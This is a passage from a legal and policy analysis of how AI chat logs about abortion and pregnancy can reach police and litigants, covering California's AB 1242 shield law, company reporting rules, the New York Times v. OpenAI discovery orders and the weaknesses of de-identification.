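A Delaware company with headquarters in California has no signature to rely on. The warrant's supporting papers may mention a fetus or request messages about pills, and either should make the company suspicious. Its staff should ask the detective in writing whether he is investigating how the pregnancy ended and whether he will use the records in an abortion case. He can refuse to answer, but that would give the company more reason to decline. I would have staff ask this about every out-of-state warrant, whatever the charge, so that asking doesn't hint at what is in Leah's account.

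Staff shouldn't read Leah's chats to find out. If they found the word "misoprostol", they would learn something about her but very little about what the detective is investigating.

| What the warrant concerns | Whether AB 1242 blocks it |
| --- | --- |
| Supplying pills to a woman nine weeks pregnant | Yes, if the company knows or should know |
| Concealing a death after a loss at 18 weeks | Only if the company has reason to think police are also investigating an abortion |
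| A death after pills taken at 31 weeks | Probably not, because California allows abortion after viability only to protect the woman's life or health |
| Endangering a fetus by using drugs | No |
| A federal crime | No, because the law covers only demands from other states |

The known cases mostly fall in the lower rows of the table because most prosecutions involve alleged drug use, and Latice Fisher and the Durham teenager were both well past viability. California's law is most useful to people who help a woman early in pregnancy, such as a clinician who mails her abortion pills or a friend who pays for them.

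### Civil subpoenas in California

Someone suing under Texas House Bill 7 would face other obstacles. Under rules published in April, OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands from the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for Northern California. A lawyer with a subpoena from any other state must first have a California court reissue it. OpenAI also warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, phone number or IP address alone. That could hinder a stranger seeking an award, but a former partner would know Leah's email address.

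According to EFF, AB 1242 bars California judges and clerks from issuing subpoenas for other states' cases over lawful abortions in California. This helps a Texan who travelled to Los Angeles for an abortion, but it may not help one who took abortion pills at home in Houston. A companion law, AB 2091, restricts subpoenas for out-of-state suits whose purpose is to punish people. Texas's House Bill 7 lets people sue without having suffered any harm, so a suit under it plausibly counts as punitive, though the plaintiff's lawyer would argue otherwise.

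In any case, if the Stored Communications Act covers assistants, the subpoena could produce only Leah's account records.

### Washington, New York and the first tests

A similar law that Washington passed in 2023 bars communications companies based there from knowingly assisting other states' investigations of protected reproductive care, which is relevant to Microsoft and its Copilot assistant. New York's shield law mostly restricts courts and public officials. For example, a county clerk there can't issue a subpoena for another state's case over an abortion that New York protects. New York has no close equivalent of California's rule for companies headquartered in the state.

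California also widened its own law in 2023 by passing SB 345. State employees may no longer help investigate protected care that a California clinician provides, "regardless of the patient's location", according to a summary by the Williams Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. This covers telehealth prescriptions to patients in states that ban such care.

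The best-known tests of shield laws so far have involved doctors. In early 2025 a Texas judge ordered Margaret Carpenter, the New York doctor whom Louisiana had indicted, to pay more than $100,000 for sending pills to a Texas patient. A clerk in Ulster County, New York, refused to register the judgment. The Texas attorney general sued the clerk, and a New York judge ruled against Texas later that year. In January 2026 California's governor refused to extradite another doctor to Louisiana. In both disputes officials in the shielding state predictably upheld their own state's policy, but a federal court might be less sympathetic.

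The Right to Life League, which opposed AB 1242, says the law violates the Constitution's requirement that states give full faith and credit to each other's laws and court proceedings. California has good replies. The requirement is strictest for final judgments, and a warrant is issued long before a judgment. The Supreme Court has also accepted since the nineteenth century that no state has to enforce another's criminal law.

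Even if California wins that argument, a company could face consequences in other states. ZwillGen expected officials in states with bans to use their long-arm laws against companies that refuse to produce records. Florida's law, for example, gives an out-of-state company 20 business days to produce them. ZwillGen thought AB 1242 should protect a company from accusations of wilful disobedience until a court decides which law prevails. An AI company with offices, data centres or government contracts in Texas has much more at stake there than a family doctor in New York does.

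### Reports that companies make unprompted

Police also receive chats they never requested. In the Florida stalking case, OpenAI told the FBI that a user had repeatedly described plans to hurt a former girlfriend. The FBI told local police, who found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. OpenAI hasn't said how often it makes such reports, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

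Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it. OpenAI sent 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, more than 800 for every police request for content. A 15-year-old who describes her pregnancy in words isn't sending such material, but a photograph she uploads to ask about a symptom could set off a filter for it. A trained person should therefore look at the photograph before the company reports her.

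A woman asking about abortion can easily sound alarming to software. "I can't have this baby, I need it gone tonight" contains no threat to anyone, but a filter trained on violent messages might flag it. A human reviewer who believes that a fetus is a person might then count it among the "others" whom OpenAI's rule on threats protects. A company can prevent this with a few written rules:

- "Others" means people who have been born. The company never reports someone for seeking an abortion, losing a pregnancy or using drugs while pregnant.
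- Threats against a pregnant woman, a clinic or its staff count in the ordinary way. So does a man's plan to put abortion pills in his partner's drink.
- A lawyer approves any report from a conversation that mentions a pregnancy.
- The report contains only the threat and whatever police need to find the people involved, and leaves out the rest of the account.

Before each release, testers should also send several thousand invented reproductive health questions through the filter, including some angry or desperate ones, and count how many reach a human reviewer.

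Supporters of abortion bans could fairly object that the company is choosing which crimes to report. Companies already make that choice, since American law generally doesn't require them to report other people's crimes, and they don't report users who admit to tax evasion. If the Stored Communications Act covers assistants, it also largely bars a company from volunteering the content of a chat about an abortion that is already over, since nobody is in danger.

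The families suing over Tumbler Ridge say OpenAI should have acted on what it knew, and a company facing such lawsuits will be tempted to lower its reporting threshold for everybody. It could instead lower the threshold for threats to shoot people and keep its rules on pregnancy the same.

### The New York Times case

The chats of hundreds of millions of people became evidence in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, though no warrant or subpoena named those people. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train ChatGPT and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Its lawyers wanted users' conversations so they could show how often it did.

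On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs that it would otherwise delete. From then on, OpenAI kept a copy of deleted and temporary chats even after they disappeared from users' screens. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered businesses that built products on OpenAI's models, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. A hospital with an Enterprise contract could therefore still erase its staff's chats on schedule, while a patient using the free version at home could not have their chats erased.

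OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The company said in October that it would keep storing a limited set of data from April to September because the Times still demanded it. Only a small legal and security team can open the data, and OpenAI may use it only to meet legal obligations.

A search warrant is also a legal obligation. If Leah had deleted a chat in July 2025, police might still be able to get it more than a year later. OpenAI has not published a date for erasing the data, and the case was still ongoing in November 2026.

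### Why users had no say

At least two outsiders asked to join the case in mid-2025 to oppose the order, and Wang refused both. One was a company without a lawyer, and companies can't represent themselves in federal court. The other, a user named Aidan Hunt, argued that the order created a mass surveillance programme. Wang replied that ordering a private company to keep data for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance.

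Federal rules let an outsider join a lawsuit as of right only if the outcome threatens an interest that the existing parties don't adequately protect. Otherwise the judge decides whether to allow it, and considers how much delay the newcomer would cause. A privacy dispute would have distracted from a copyright case, and millions of users could have made the same request.

Users therefore depended on OpenAI to argue for their privacy. It did so at length, but it also had a strong interest in keeping evidence from the people suing it, which gives a judge reason to be suspicious. Courts sometimes appoint a lawyer to represent people who can't appear, such as children in custody disputes. A judge could do the same for users in a case like this and have the companies pay.

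### From 20 million chats to 108 million

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed. According to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. Under this order, unlike the first, deleting a chat or using a temporary one protected people.

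In its November filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats might support their claim that ChatGPT recites their articles. That is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant ones and hand over only those.

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026, rejecting both that offer and the privacy objection. The reasoning on relevance works against someone like Leah. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was *fair use*, which copyright law permits, and conversations unrelated to news can help to test that defence by showing what else people use ChatGPT for. A chat about a miscarriage is therefore relevant. Stein also contrasted the chats with secretly recorded phone calls,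 because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million chats to the writers suing it in a related class action, an order that OpenAI (2025) also contested. In March 2026 she ordered it to produce two further sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, once the two sides had agreed how to de-identify them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits. This brought the total to 108 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the two later sets date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reciting copyrighted text.

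In the same order, Wang found that OpenAI had sent a witness to a deposition without preparing him properly. A judge can easily see a company's privacy objections as stalling when it has that kind of record.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs and for hiding its ability to search for their articles over two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the *Daily News*, accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). A news search in early December found no ruling on the request. The main copyright question was also undecided in early November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described both sides as waiting for the judge.

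As the accusation shows, a company that deletes chats quickly takes a risk, because once it expects a lawsuit, its routine deletions can look like destruction of evidence. To protect itself, it should put its deletion schedule in writing before any dispute begins and record every date it suspends or resumes deletion.

### Whether removing names hides a pregnancy

De-identification works well against someone searching for a user by name or email address, but much less well against someone who already knows part of her story.

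The best-known failure of anonymization involved a similar number of records. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each user's name with a number. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people who shared her surname. They could combine her searches because AOL had labeled them all with the same number.

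A conversation can reveal who someone is even without account details. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes a real chat in which a woman says that her husband has threatened to kill her and plans to leave for Kuwait and divorce her from there. The article argues that removing her account details would barely slow down anyone trying to identify her. Techdirt opposes the order, but anyone who knows the family would probably agree that the chat gives her away.

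Pregnancy makes it easier to identify someone from a redacted chat because it can be dated to the week. At the national birth rate, a county of 10,000 people has about two births a week, so roughly two or three women there are nine weeks pregnant at any time. If Leah's chat keeps the county, the date and "nine weeks", a neighbour who knows she was unwell that month could probably identify her without her name. If the redaction leaves only the state, she is one of several hundred women. Removing the county therefore protects her more than removing her name.

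The assistant's replies need the same treatment as the user's messages. If memory is on, a reply about bleeding may include the name of the user's town from an earlier chat.

Courts won't necessarily accept heavy redaction. In January 2026 Wang called OpenAI's redaction of the 20 million chats "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo the work quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). She had a practical reason to worry, because software that removes every name and date also removes them from the quoted news stories the publishers are trying to find. A company could leave passages that match an article intact and strip place names, dates and weeks of pregnancy from what the user typed about herself.

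Leah's main protection in such a case would be the limits on who can read the chats. A court order restricts what lawyers and their experts may do with the material, and they are searching it for newspaper articles. They have no reason to trace a woman who asked about bleeding, and a judge could punish them if they did. The danger is that the material spreads further, for example if somebody steals it, files a chat as a public exhibit or keeps a copy after the case ends.

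An AI company that receives a bulk order should negotiate over who can access the chats and for how long, as well as what is redacted. It can ask the judge to let it keep the chats on computers it controls, where the other side's experts can search but not copy them. It can also ask for a ban on trying to identify users and a rule that nobody may pass the chats to police without giving the company a chance to object. It should ask for a date by which everyone must destroy their copies, and tell users when that date arrives.
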